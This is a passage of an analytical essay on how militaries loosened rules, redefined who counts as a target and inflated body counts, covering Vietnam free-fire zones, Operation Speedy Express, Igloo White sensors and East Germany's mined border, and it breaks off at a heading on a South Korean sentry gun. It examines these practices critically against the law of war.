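# Redefining the rules to fit what automation can handle: from free-fire zones to AI agents

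## What the law of war requires, and three ways to make it easier to meet

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, lets soldiers attack fighters and military objects but forbids them to attack civilians. Obeying it takes judgement that some weapons and some soldiers lack. A landmine reacts to a footstep and a heat sensor to a warm body, whether the person is a farmer or a fighter. When a machine or a hurried institution cannot make the distinction a rule requires, its operator can improve the machine or stop using it. The operator can also leave the machine as it is and change the rule, the area where the rule applies, or the method of counting mistakes. Armies made such changes in Vietnam and have made them since. Similar changes have accompanied automation in welfare offices, on the roads and in the companies that now deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such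 as a browser or a payment account to act over many steps.

People have the same difficulty as sensors. In *Free Fire Zones*, the reporter Lewis M. Simons describes American troops in Vietnam who seldom knew which villages were on their side. The guerrillas commonly wore black cotton clothes like those of most peasants, so a soldier could see someone clearly and still not know whether that person was an enemy.

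### What an attacker owes

Most of the relevant rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the basic rule, distinction, under which the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this principle the cornerstone of the law of war.

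Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the listed categories of fighters, so there is no civilian mark for a sensor to detect. Under its presumption of civilian status, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The article also says that a population keeps its civilian character when there are fighters among it, so a few fighters in a village do not make the villagers targets.

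Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Whether a civilian may be attacked therefore depends on what they are doing, and can change within the hour. The article also bans indiscriminate attacks, which strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. One example is a bombardment that treats several separate military targets in a town as a single target. Another is a disproportionate attack, which can be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

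Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Under the article's final sentence, nothing in it authorises any attack on civilians, so giving a warning does not make it lawful to attack civilians who stay.

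More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The main rules still bind both countries as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* includes distinction, proportionality and the duties to verify, cancel and warn, and it lists them as applying in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

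That list omits the presumption of civilian status, the rule that matters most for a machine whose classifications are often uncertain. The US Defense Department rejected the presumption in its 2015 Law of War Manual and adopted it in July 2023. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, criticised the reversal in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They point out that the diplomats who drafted Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" because they wanted a less legalistic word that a soldier could understand. They also note that the treaty rule applies only when the attacker has some doubt. Britain applies it only when there is "substantial doubt". Nasu and Watts call the rule's status in customary law unsettled.

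W. Hays Parks, a former US military lawyer, complained that the presumption of civilian status "shifts the burden entirely onto a force engaged in offensive operations". That is roughly accurate, but it is hard to see as a defect, because somebody has to carry the risk of a wrong guess, and without the presumption it is the person being targeted. The 2015 Manual made a better objection, that fighters would hide among civilians to exploit the attacker's hesitation. Fighters do gain from hiding, but Additional Protocol I already forbids using civilians as shields and provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties.

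### Rules of engagement

Soldiers in the field mostly work from rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) says a government may make these rules stricter than the law but never looser. For instance, some governments accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law allows.

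If the rules of engagement are stricter than the law requires, a commander can therefore loosen them quite a lot without breaking the law, though more civilians may die as a result. Outsiders will also struggle to judge the change because the full US standing rules are secret.

The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* gives an early example, the order at Bunker Hill in 1775 not to shoot until you see the whites of their eyes, and jokes that it is too clear and too brief to qualify. Drafters do want rules to be clear and brief, however. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) advises military lawyers to write rules that soldiers can remember and apply under stress. For soldiers' pocket cards, it recommends short sentences with one idea in each and no qualified language where the drafter can avoid it, though it concedes that qualifications are often necessary. The treaty contains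 many of them ("unless and for such time as", "everything feasible"), so the rule tends to lose detail on its way to the soldier, even when no machine is involved.

Political leaders sometimes also favour looser rules. On March 2, 2026, the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "stupid rules of engagement" and suggested that they may get in the way of winning. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, responded that Hegseth had already replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. It said it would try to assess whether these steps unlawfully raised the risk to civilians, but did not conclude that they were unlawful. By its account, fewer people inside the US military now have the job of noticing when a loosened rule goes wrong.

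### Place, category and count

Suppose an operator has a crude test, such as "is anyone there?", but the rule requires a finer one. The operator can keep the crude test and still appear to comply by changing the place, the category or the count.

Changing the place means restricting or clearing an area so that the crude test makes few errors there, or declaring that this has been done. For example, a fence around a minefield doesn't change how the mines work, but if it keeps farmers out, anyone who steps on a mine is more likely to be a soldier.

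Changing the category means replacing the legal or moral category with a feature that is easier to detect. US rules of engagement lawfully allow something similar. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, the *Operational Law Handbook* explains, soldiers may fire on its members without seeing a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The basis for firing moves "from conduct to status". This works fairly well against a uniformed army, because the uniform is a good sign of membership. Against guerrillas in black cotton, soldiers need some other sign. If they use the black cotton itself, the category has quietly changed from "fighter" to "person dressed like a peasant".

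Changing the count means changing what gets recorded as an error, or how many errors the operator will tolerate. For example, if an army records everyone it kills as an enemy, its records will never show a mistaken killing.

Any of these changes can shift the burden from the attacker, who has to justify firing under the treaty, to the person in the field, who then has to show that they should be spared. Simons identifies this reversal as the legal flaw in Vietnam's free-fire zones, where officials warned civilians to leave and then presumed that anyone still there was a lawful target. Some of the peasants who received the warning leaflets could not read. The 1977 treaty came too late to govern that war, but Simons relies on older, more general bans on direct attacks on civilians and on indiscriminate attacks.

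### A worked example

An invented case shows how much difference the place can make. An area holds 180 fighters, and the rule is "fire at anyone present". The rule makes no attempt to tell people apart, so the share of fighters among the people exposed to fire is simply their share among the people there:

share = fighters ÷ (fighters + civilians)

If clearance leaves 20 civilians behind, the share is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. If 600 civilians stay, it is 180 ÷ 780, or 23%. The table also assumes, for illustration, that the firing kills one person in ten.

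| | Area cleared | Area not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 180 | 180 |
| Civilians present | 20 | 600 |
| Fighters as a share of those exposed | 90% | 23% |
| Deaths | 18 fighters, 2 civilians | 18 fighters, 60 civilians |
| Civilian deaths on record, if everyone killed counts as an enemy | 0 | 0 |

The rule and the weapon are the same in both columns, so the large improvement comes entirely from clearing the area. Suppose a much better weapon were used in the uncleared area, one that recognised and spared nine civilians in ten while still firing on every fighter. It would expose 180 fighters and 60 civilians, so fighters would make up 75% of the people exposed. Clearing the area and using the crude weapon does better than that, so a commander or an engineer has an obvious reason, and not a cynical one, to find clearance attractive.

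Even at 90%, the order would be unlawful under Additional Protocol I. The treaty sets no percentage at which a whole area becomes a lawful target, and each of the 20 remaining civilians is still protected. The proportionality rule does not make the order lawful either, because it covers harm to bystanders from an attack on a military target, and this order makes the bystanders themselves targets.

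The bottom row of the table is worrying because a commander who reads the reports from both areas will see 20 enemies killed in the cleared area and 78 in the uncleared one. If the commander's goal is to kill enemies, the uncleared area will look almost four times as successful. Changing the count hides the failed clearance and, worse, makes it look like a success.

### When restriction is honest

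Restricting a machine to conditions it can handle is ordinary safety practice, as when factories put robots in cages, and it may well be the right thing to do. Article 58 of the treaty requires parties to try to move civilians under their control away from military objectives. Most autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention) already operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*.

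Some changes to a place even improve the test. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes checkpoints where soldiers use signs, barricades and loudspeakers to slow approaching cars. A driver's response gives the soldiers evidence of intent that they would not have on an open road. Declaring an area hostile, by contrast, gives them no evidence about anyone in it. A driver who misunderstands the signals at a checkpoint may still come under fire, and the handbook says the method is much harder to apply on convoys and foot patrols, where soldiers cannot arrange their surroundings.

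Three questions separate the honest cases from the rest, and the first is whether the area was really cleared. Both areas in the example could have the same label on a map, so someone has to find out who is there before the firing starts, and keep checking because civilians return. If 160 of the civilians who left the cleared area come back to their fields, fighters drop from 90% of the people there to half.

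The error can only be measured independently, because the operator's own record shows zero in both columns. To tell 2 civilian deaths from 60, someone has to establish who the dead were by a method that does not assume the answer.

When a person opens the gate of a robot's cage, a well-designed robot stops and the factory loses some production, so the operator bears the loss caused by the machine's poor perception. In the free-fire zone, the farmer suffers the harm from a mistake, and the operator has no financial reason to improve.

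Even when states sincerely try to restrict a weapon, the restrictions can fall short, as they did with landmines. In 1996 states agreed on rules to protect civilians from mines, including fencing and monitoring. A year later, according to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states judged these rules insufficient for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines.

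## Free-fire zones and body counts in Vietnam, 1962–1973

American commanders in Vietnam had great firepower but limited knowledge of whom they were firing at. Gunners normally needed permission from a South Vietnamese official before shelling a village, but in a free-fire zone troops could fire without further clearance. In theory, the civilians had already left, so anyone still inside was an enemy.

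### How a zone came about

Before an area became a free-fire zone, soldiers or officials moved the villagers out, often to relocation camps, or told them to leave. Aircraft dropped leaflets, and crews broadcast warnings over loudspeakers. Once South Vietnamese authorities approved the boundaries, American and allied forces could fire into the area at will.

Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, issued the written rules. The Department of the Army (1970) reprinted many of them as exhibits to its inquiry into the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American troops killed about 500 villagers. In a directive of October 1966, MACV told commanders to warn people before air strikes "whenever possible" and said that the blame for military action should fall on the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas.

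People who left got little help. The joint American and South Vietnamese campaign plan for 1968 allowed refugees 30 days of emergency care, which officials could extend by another 30. The planners expected them to return home by then or, if military operations prevented that, to settle somewhere secure.

A directive of January 1968 sets out what a zone changed for the artillery. "Unobserved fire" means that nobody is watching the target.

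| Where the target is | What the gunners needed |
|---|---|
| Specified strike zone | South Vietnamese approval of the zone itself, and then unobserved fire at any target inside it |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone | No local approval for enemy troops in contact, or for a target in view and clearly hostile; approval from a local official or commander for anything else |
| Village or hamlet with noncombatants in it | An observer, approval from the province or district chief, and a warning unless a ground operation was under way that a warning would jeopardise |

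Outside the zones, somebody had to approve many of the individual targets, but inside a zone one approval covered the whole area. Province chiefs gave this approval routinely, according to the historian Gareth Porter in *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre*. They could not account for everyone who might be there later, such as a family that walked home the following week.

The military also changed the name from "free fire zones", which Porter dates to 1965, to "specified strike zones", the term used in MACV's directives by October 1966. People in the field kept using the old name. According to Porter's later article in The Nation, *The Untold Story of My Lai* (2018), a South Vietnamese field worker reported two days after My Lai that 427 people had died there and in nearby hamlets. Lt. Col. William Guinn, an American adviser in the province, read a translation of the report. He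 later testified that he had not believed it, and that even if it were true he did not consider the deaths a war crime, "because that was a free fire zone out there".

### Zones with people in them

Much of the October 1966 directive is humane. It describes the war as flowing back and forth across the fields of "the hapless rice farmer", who has little say in which side controls the hamlet, and it calls for more restraint from soldiers than a battlefield normally requires. It also says that planners should draw strike zones "to exclude populated areas except those in accepted VC bases". These bases included villages that the Viet Cong (VC) had held for years, so the directive itself allowed some strike zones to include inhabited villages.

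When the My Lai inquiry's report summarised this directive, it kept the first half of the sentence and left out the exception. The Nation calls this a cover-up that protected General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968. The omission is hard to excuse, although the inquiry printed the complete sentence in its volume of exhibits.

Porter goes further and argues that the exception shows a policy of treating civilians in Viet Cong areas as combatants. The text alone does not quite establish this, because it specifies where a commander may draw a zone but not what the residents are owed. According to another MACV directive, from April 1967, people who have lived under Viet Cong control "are not necessarily hostile" and may not have chosen it. The January 1968 artillery rules are ambiguous too. They permit unobserved fire at all targets in a zone and require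 an observer for villages, without specifying which rule applies to a village inside a zone.

Westmoreland's understanding of the policy is much clearer. His 1976 memoir, which Porter quotes, says that once the zones existed "anybody who remained had to be considered an enemy combatant". In 1967 he visited Tiger Force, a commando platoon of the 101st Airborne Division, and explained the system using colours. He said people in the relocation camps were green, meaning safe, and enemy soldiers were red. He called people outside the camps "pink as far as we're concerned", meaning communist sympathisers who were not supposed to be there.

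### The legal objection and the defence

Simons argued that free-fire zones were legally flawed because they shifted the burden of protecting civilians from the army to the civilians themselves. Simons held that civilians keep their protection after a warning, so the army must still distinguish them from combatants when it aims.

Defenders reply that critics have misread the rules. Schmehl's *The Rules of Engagement in the 2nd Indochina War*, written for a veterans' group, lists the many restrictions on American forces and says that free-fire zones needed South Vietnamese approval and remained subject to every other rule of engagement. Schmehl quotes Senator Barry Goldwater, who thought the restrictions had as much to do with American casualties as the enemy did. The academic chapter *The Vietnam War and International Law* (2024) partly supports the defence. Army regulations required fire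 in the zones to follow the established rules of engagement, which called for "every effort" to avoid civilian casualties. The chapter concludes that American practice generally complied with the laws of war, but accepts that a number of units probably did kill anyone they met.

Defenders of free-fire zones are right that the laws of war still applied there, but the presumption that anyone in the zone was hostile left few occasions to apply them. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, a sympathetic definition, describes an area cleared of civilians in which any remaining people are "assumed to be hostile forces", and then says the commander must still obey the laws of war. But a soldier who assumes that everyone in view is hostile sees no civilians to spare. Unobserved fire makes this worse, since a gunner who cannot see the target cannot apply a rule about individuals.

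The rules also did not always reach the troops. American commanders carried wallet cards telling them to use firepower "with care and discrimination", but Simons, who reported from Vietnam for the Associated Press, says the cards often stayed in a pocket for the whole tour. The Pentagon added more directives over time, including one that allowed a free-fire zone only after the civilians had left. An Army lawyer, Mark Martens, later judged all these rules "radically ineffective".

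### Who was still there

Some villagers could not read the leaflets, and hurried, forcible evacuations left others behind. In the Song Ve Valley, where Tiger Force operated in 1967, people refused to go, and the Army then declared the entire basin a free-fire zone. A zone was supposed to be safe to shell because it was empty, but the Army declared this one after attempts to clear it had failed. Douglas Teeters, a former private in the platoon, told the Toledo Blade in 2003, "If they were civilians, what can you do? They shouldn't have been out there."

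The newspaper reviewed thousands of military records on Tiger Force. The Army had investigated 30 war-crime cases against the platoon, 19 of which arose in free-fire zones. Platoon members entered villages and opened fire on civilians at least a dozen times. The 19 cases do not prove that the zones caused the killings, because the records as reported do not show how much time the platoon spent inside them. Officers' sworn statements are better evidence of a link. At least eight officers with authority over the platoon, mostly captains and majors, told investigators that a free-fire zone gave the men the right to "kill anything that moved". Gary Solis, a former Marine prosecutor, told the paper that a free-fire zone "doesn't mean a free-crime zone". The officers had probably not taught their men the correct rule, since they misunderstood it themselves.

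Soldiers who did look for signs of the enemy relied on what they could see from a distance. In the Mekong Delta, the densely populated rice country south of Saigon, one such sign was running. A sergeant in the Ninth Infantry Division wrote to Army leaders that helicopters would hover over a man in the fields until he took fright and ran, and then shoot him. He called this the "number one killer" of unarmed civilians. Running was a very poor test, because the helicopter caused the behaviour that the gunner then treated as guilt. The rules that Schmehl lists, however, required troops to order a fleeing enemy to halt and, if he kept running, to aim at his legs.

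Black clothing was another sign. Major William Taylor recalled that he was flying over rice paddies with Colonel Ira Hunt, a senior officer of the division, when the door gunner opened fire on two people below. Taylor asked how Hunt knew they were Viet Cong. Hunt answered that they were wearing black pajamas. When Taylor said he thought field workers wore those, Hunt replied, "No, not around here." The journalist Nick Turse collected this account and the sergeant's letters for Type Investigations (2008).

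Early night-vision devices helped helicopter crews see people in the dark but did little to help them identify who those people were. John Paul Vann, who ran the American pacification effort in the Delta, went along on night missions and found crews using the devices to fire on any people, houses or water buffalo they spotted. Vann's deputy said the crews made no attempt to work out who the people were.

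Louis Janowski, another adviser in the Delta, estimated the result in an internal report in 1970. He had flown on helicopter missions and evacuated enough old people and children to believe that the gunships killed guerrillas in proportion to their share of the population, so that if 8% of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 8% of the dead were too. The formula in the previous section gives the same result for a rule that makes no distinctions. Janowski was reporting an impression, though, and had no count of who the dead were.

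### The body count

The American command used the count of enemy dead to measure success, so the count mostly hid this when it should have exposed some of it.

The reasoning behind body counts was understandable. Washington never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so the military hoped to win by attrition, killing communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. With few captured cities to mark on a map, commanders needed another measure of progress. The chapter *The War in Numbers* (2024) describes how they turned to statistics, and how the statistics then changed what people did. In 1964, for instance, American advisers began rating South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols went where there were the most fishing boats rather than where they were most likely to find guerrillas.

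Officers who reported low body counts put their promotions at risk. They counted civilians caught in crossfire as enemy troops, or made figures up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, described being pressed on the radio for a number he did not have, and giving one (250, in his example) to stop the caller asking. MACV then added to the counts it received. For every 100 reported dead, it assumed that another 28 enemy soldiers had later died of their wounds or been permanently disabled, and by 1967 it had raised that figure to 35. At the higher rate, an invented count of 250 would become about 338 enemy losses.

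Several former generals later condemned the body count, and one called it "a fake – totally worthless". Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said that units often inflated the count. Guenter Lewy, a political scientist who generally defended American conduct, estimated in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that about a third of those recorded as enemy dead may have been civilians. His estimate was more an informed assumption than a measurement, since nobody had gone back to identify the bodies.

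*The War in Numbers* argues, however, that the deaths Americans failed to count at least roughly balanced the false ones they reported. Americans never saw most of the communist soldiers who died. Bombs and shells killed some in places nobody inspected, disease killed others, and comrades carried bodies away. The American claim of 851,000 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1972 is not obviously inconsistent with Vietnam's later figures of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war.

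The total may therefore have been about right, with guerrillas who died unseen in the jungle offsetting farmers who were recorded as guerrillas. That matters for judging whether attrition was working, but those farmers were still killed and counted as enemy dead.

MACV also changed the rules for counting living enemy forces. In 1967 its analysts wanted to raise their estimate of communist strength, but its two top generals worried about how the press would react. The generals suggested leaving the part-time village militias out of the total. In October MACV dropped both the militias and the political cadres, which lowered the published strength from 295,840 to 235,852. The pressure for low numbers soon affected the estimates of regular troops. MACV's listing for 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July it admitted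 that the January figure had been 93,501. In this case the bad count hurt the Americans themselves, because a more accurate one might have made them take warnings of the offensive more seriously.

### Operation Speedy Express

The most destructive combined use of free-fire zones and body counts was Operation Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division ran in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 through May 1969. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 267 American dead, and it captured 748 weapons.

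That is nearly 15 bodies for every weapon. The ratio alone does not show that the dead were unarmed, because a helicopter crew cannot easily collect rifles from a flooded paddy and survivors may carry them off. The sergeant gave another explanation in his letters to Army leaders, which he signed "Concerned Sergeant" or left unsigned. Soldiers had to hand in any weapon they reported, so they would say that bullets had destroyed it or that it had fallen into a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals had no water.

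Major Edwin Deagle, the second-inommand of one of the division's ten infantry battalions, analysed the figures and found that his battalion alone accounted for 40% of the captured weapons. All ten battalions served under the same general. Where each battalion fought may explain some of the gap, but the rest is hard to explain if the other nine were mostly killing armed men.

The sergeant blamed pressure from above. He said he knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, only of commanders "riding us all the time to get a big body count". He also described how officers got around a safeguard, a map overlay that showed artillery observers which places were populated. When one observer refused to fire on a village because it was on the overlay, the battalion commander lost his temper over the radio and falsely declared that the unit was in contact with the enemy so that the observer would shoot.

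Hunt denied all this in a 2006 interview and found it unbelievable that anyone would "shoot innocent civilians just to increase a body count". A good deal of testimony contradicts him. David Hackworth, who commanded a battalion in the division, wrote that "a lot of innocent Vietnamese civilians got slaughtered" because Hunt and the division's commander, Julian Ewell, pushed for high body counts. An officer who reviewed the sergeant's first letter for the Army's acting general counsel thought the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy one, would be "practically irresistible".

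The communists' National Liberation Front claimed in December 1969 that the division had slaughtered 3,000 people in four months, most of them women, children and the old. An American official told *Newsweek* reporters in 1971 that as many as 5,000 noncombatants had died, according to Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010). The Army's inspector general later estimated between 5,000 and 7,000, which is 46% to 64% of the reported enemy dead, although nobody knows how many people appear in both figures. The Front's figure was lower than the inspector general's, though American officials habitually dismissed such communist reports as propaganda.

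None of this led to a full investigation at the time. The Army's criminal investigators tentatively identified the sergeant in September 1971, and senior officials shut the inquiry down within weeks. There is no record that anyone contacted him.

### Igloo White

While the Ninth Division was guessing who the people in rice fields were, the Air Force was trying to automate detection on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the road network through Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies south. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* explains that the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into neutral Laos to stop the trucks, so it dropped sensors there. The sensor program, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967 and was the surviving part of a plan for a barrier against infiltration that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had taken up in 1966.

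Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) gives the most detailed account of the sensors. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 of them, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the landing. Acoustic sensors hung in trees or stuck in the ground and picked up the sound of engines and voices. Seismic sensors, the most common type, detected vibrations from vehicles and people. The batteries ran down within weeks, so crews had to keep dropping replacements.

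The signals were too weak to travel far, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a large building at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available, held electronic maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. When a convoy passed a string of sensors, analysts could work out its speed and direction. For example, if sensors 500 metres apart tripped one minute apart, the trucks were travelling at 30 kilometres an hour and would be 2.5 kilometres further on in five minutes. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive in about that time.

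A single reading meant only that something had made a noise or shaken the ground. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, all set off the sensors. The North Vietnamese learned to create false signals by driving animals along the trail, and they hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical "people sniffers". Airmen on the relay planes could listen to the microphones to help identify the source. The location also helped, because an engine at night on a military supply road is decent evidence of an enemy truck, and much better evidence than black clothing in a paddy is of an enemy fighter.

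The system also covered people on foot, although seismic sensors cannot distinguish a soldier's footsteps from a villager's. The Vietnam War Commemoration describes one sector of 100 by 40 kilometres for vehicles and another of 100 by 20 kilometres for people, which reached into South Vietnam.

Even against trucks, the aircraft attacked an area. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck accurately enough to aim a bomb at it. "We never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets," he said, so the aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone where the trucks should be. These zones were small, temporary strike zones based on predictions from the sensor network. AC-130 gunships, the most effective aircraft against trucks, mostly found their targets with their own sensors.

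The Seventh Air Force reported how many trucks it had destroyed or damaged each dry season, when traffic was heaviest. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted these claims by about 30%. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75%. The last two columns apply those discounts to the published totals.

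| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30% | Less 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Senate staff also noted that the number of trucks claimed for the latest year greatly exceeded the number the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. The discrepancy is embarrassing but doesn't quite disprove the claim, since the North was importing trucks and a damaged truck could return to the road and be hit again.

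The critics' numbers were also questionable. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the 75% discount arbitrary. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He did not think this proved the claims, only that it showed they were not absurd on their face.

The scale of the effort makes the uncertainty harder to accept. According to *The War in Numbers*, the United States dropped about 2.1 million tons of munitions on Laos, most of it aimed at the trail, compared with the 1.4 million tons of bombs that American and British aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War. Many trucks still got through, and in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam after driving the whole trail undetected. The published claims do not separate the trucks that sensors found from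 those that pilots found on their own, so even an accurate total would not show how well Igloo White worked.

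## Sealed borders and kill boxes, 1961–2010

Free-fire zones in Vietnam went wrong largely because people still lived in them. A closed border is a more promising place for a weapon that cannot tell people apart, since a government can fence it, put up signs and watch it for decades. East German officials and supporters of a South Korean sentry gun relied on this argument. The American kill box looks similar on a map, but it exists to keep friendly aircraft and artillery out of each other's way.

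### East Germany's mined border

About two and a half million people fled East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). To stop them, the government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and laid mines along the border with West Germany. In the 1970s it added the SM-70, a fragmentation mine fixed to the border fence and connected to a tripwire. The SM-70 detected only a disturbance of its wire, but official documents called these mines "automatic firing devices", which led many people to imagine robot guns. Birds kept setting them off, so the border troops strung a harmless wire above the tripwire for the birds to perch on.

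Chronik der Mauer, a historical website about the Wall, puts the number of SM-70s at about 60,000. The Court's judgment describes some of the people the mines killed. Klaus Seifert was 18 when he stepped on a landmine in April 1971 and lost his left leg. He reached West Germany but died there after a series of operations. Wolfgang Vogler, 25, set off a fragmentation mine in July 1974. Guards took 20 minutes to drag him to a lorry. He reached a hospital two hours later and died there.

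West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border and a private group counted 938. Nobody can settle the number, because East Germany kept the incidents secret. Berlin prosecutors later attributed 237 of 270 deaths to shooting or other violence by border forces and only 33 to mines, according to a table reprinted by the schoolbook publisher Klett.

The regime also treated an escape as an error, but not a killing. If someone got across, the guards on duty could expect the military prosecutor to investigate them. In 1984, guards shot 20-year-old Michael-Horst Schmidt in the back while he was on a ladder. Their superiors congratulated them and regretted only how much ammunition they had used.

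### The defence that the zone was fenced and signed

Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, who commanded the border troops from 1979 to 1990, gave the fullest defence of the minefields. After a Berlin court sentenced him in 1996 to six and a half years for homicide and attempted homicide, he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. *Klaus Dieter Baumgarten v. Germany* (2003) records his argument that international law did not prohibit mines along a border, that they lay only in military exclusion zones, that warning signs marked them clearly, and that high fences stopped anyone from entering by accident.

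He added that nobody had forced the fugitives into the minefields and that they knew the danger. He argued that "self-endangering behaviour" breaks the chain of cause and effect, so he was not legally responsible for the deaths. This argument shifts responsibility for the explosion from the state that laid the mine to the person who stepped on it.

Several of his factual claims are doubtful. He said the mines were a precaution against a NATO attack, but soldiers mounted the SM-70s to scatter fragments into East German territory, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of secret police records. Under a 1967 service instruction, the purpose of mines was to halt "border violators" and bring about their "arrest or annihilation". East Germany could hardly have given proper warning of the SM-70 while denying that it existed. In March 1976 a former prisoner, Michael Gartenschläger, dismantled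 one and took it to the West to prove that the device existed.

The fences did not prevent every accidental entry either. In September 1976, two boys who had run away from a children's home to reach the West walked into a minefield at night without noticing, and an explosion badly injured both.

However, the defence would have failed even if the fences had been better. The Committee said that even as a last resort, a state may use lethal force only against a proportionate threat. The fugitives threatened nobody and were trying to exercise their right to leave their own country.

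The European Court had reached a similar result two years earlier, when three more senior officials challenged their convictions. Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler had sat on the National Defence Council, which set border policy, and Egon Krenz was East Germany's last communist party leader. They relied less on fences and signs than Baumgarten did. They argued that they had followed East German law, that the border regime was essential to the state's survival, and that most countries restrict access to their borders and let guards shoot people who ignore warnings. The Court unanimously rejected their claim that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes at the time.

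The Court began with East Germany's own statutes, which allowed guards to shoot only to prevent a serious crime or to arrest someone suspected of one, and required them to preserve life where possible. Because the fugitives were unarmed, mostly very young, and often carried only a ladder, the Court did not accept that they were committing serious crimes. East German practice had avoided this difficulty by reclassifying the escapes. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, it treated a ladder as a "dangerous means", which made the climb a serious case and often a serious crime.

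The statutes regulated firearms but not mines, which came under military orders. A guard with a rifle had to give a warning in most cases, hold fire if the person looked like a child, and provide first aid afterwards. A mine can do none of these things, so replacing the guard with a mine removed these safeguards.

The Court condemned the mines and SM-70s for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and in the same sentence condemned the guards' orders to "annihilate" border violators and protect the border at all costs. In *Defending the Boundary*, the legal researcher Maya Brehm (2017) reads this as an objection to the whole categorical practice, not to automatic weapons alone. She is probably right, since human guards had shot some of the victims in the case, and a guard ordered to stop everyone at all costs applies nearly the same rule as a tripwire.

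Unlike most crude weapons, the East German devices mostly hit the people their operators wanted to stop, because a person who touches the wire at a well-sealed border is usually trying to cross. But trying to cross does not justify killing someone, so even with a perfectly sealed border, the share of lawful targets among the people exposed (in the first section's formula) would have been close to zero.

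A Turkish case that Brehm discusses comes closer to a ruling on fences and signs. Turkish security forces had mined an area around their station, fenced it, put up signs and told nearby villagers about the danger. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep in and lost a leg. In 2006 the European Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the forces, but found the precautions "clearly insufficient", especially because the minefield was on the village's grazing land. Brehm concludes that the operator must effectively keep out everyone who could trigger the weapon but may not lawfully be killed. She adds that human rights law does not completely rule out automated kill zones, although this condition will be hard to meet in practice.

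East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, announced in October 1983 that the SM-70s would be removed. The troops took down the last of them by the end of 1984 and cleared the landmines by July 1985. Chronik der Mauer attributes the decision to a United Nations weapons convention that prohibited the use of mines against civilians and took effect for East Germany in December 1983. In March 1984, more than five months after the announcement, a fragmentation mine killed Frank Mater, aged 20. The guards' orders stayed the same until the Wall fell in 1989.

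The Court also upheld a former border guard's conviction on the day it ruled against the three leaders. Judge Matti Pellonpää (2001), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pellonpää, Joined by Judge Zupančič*, would have treated the guard differently. He wrote that the leaders had helped to create the system and could not invoke it with "clean hands", while the guard was to some extent its victim.

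### South Korea's sentry gun

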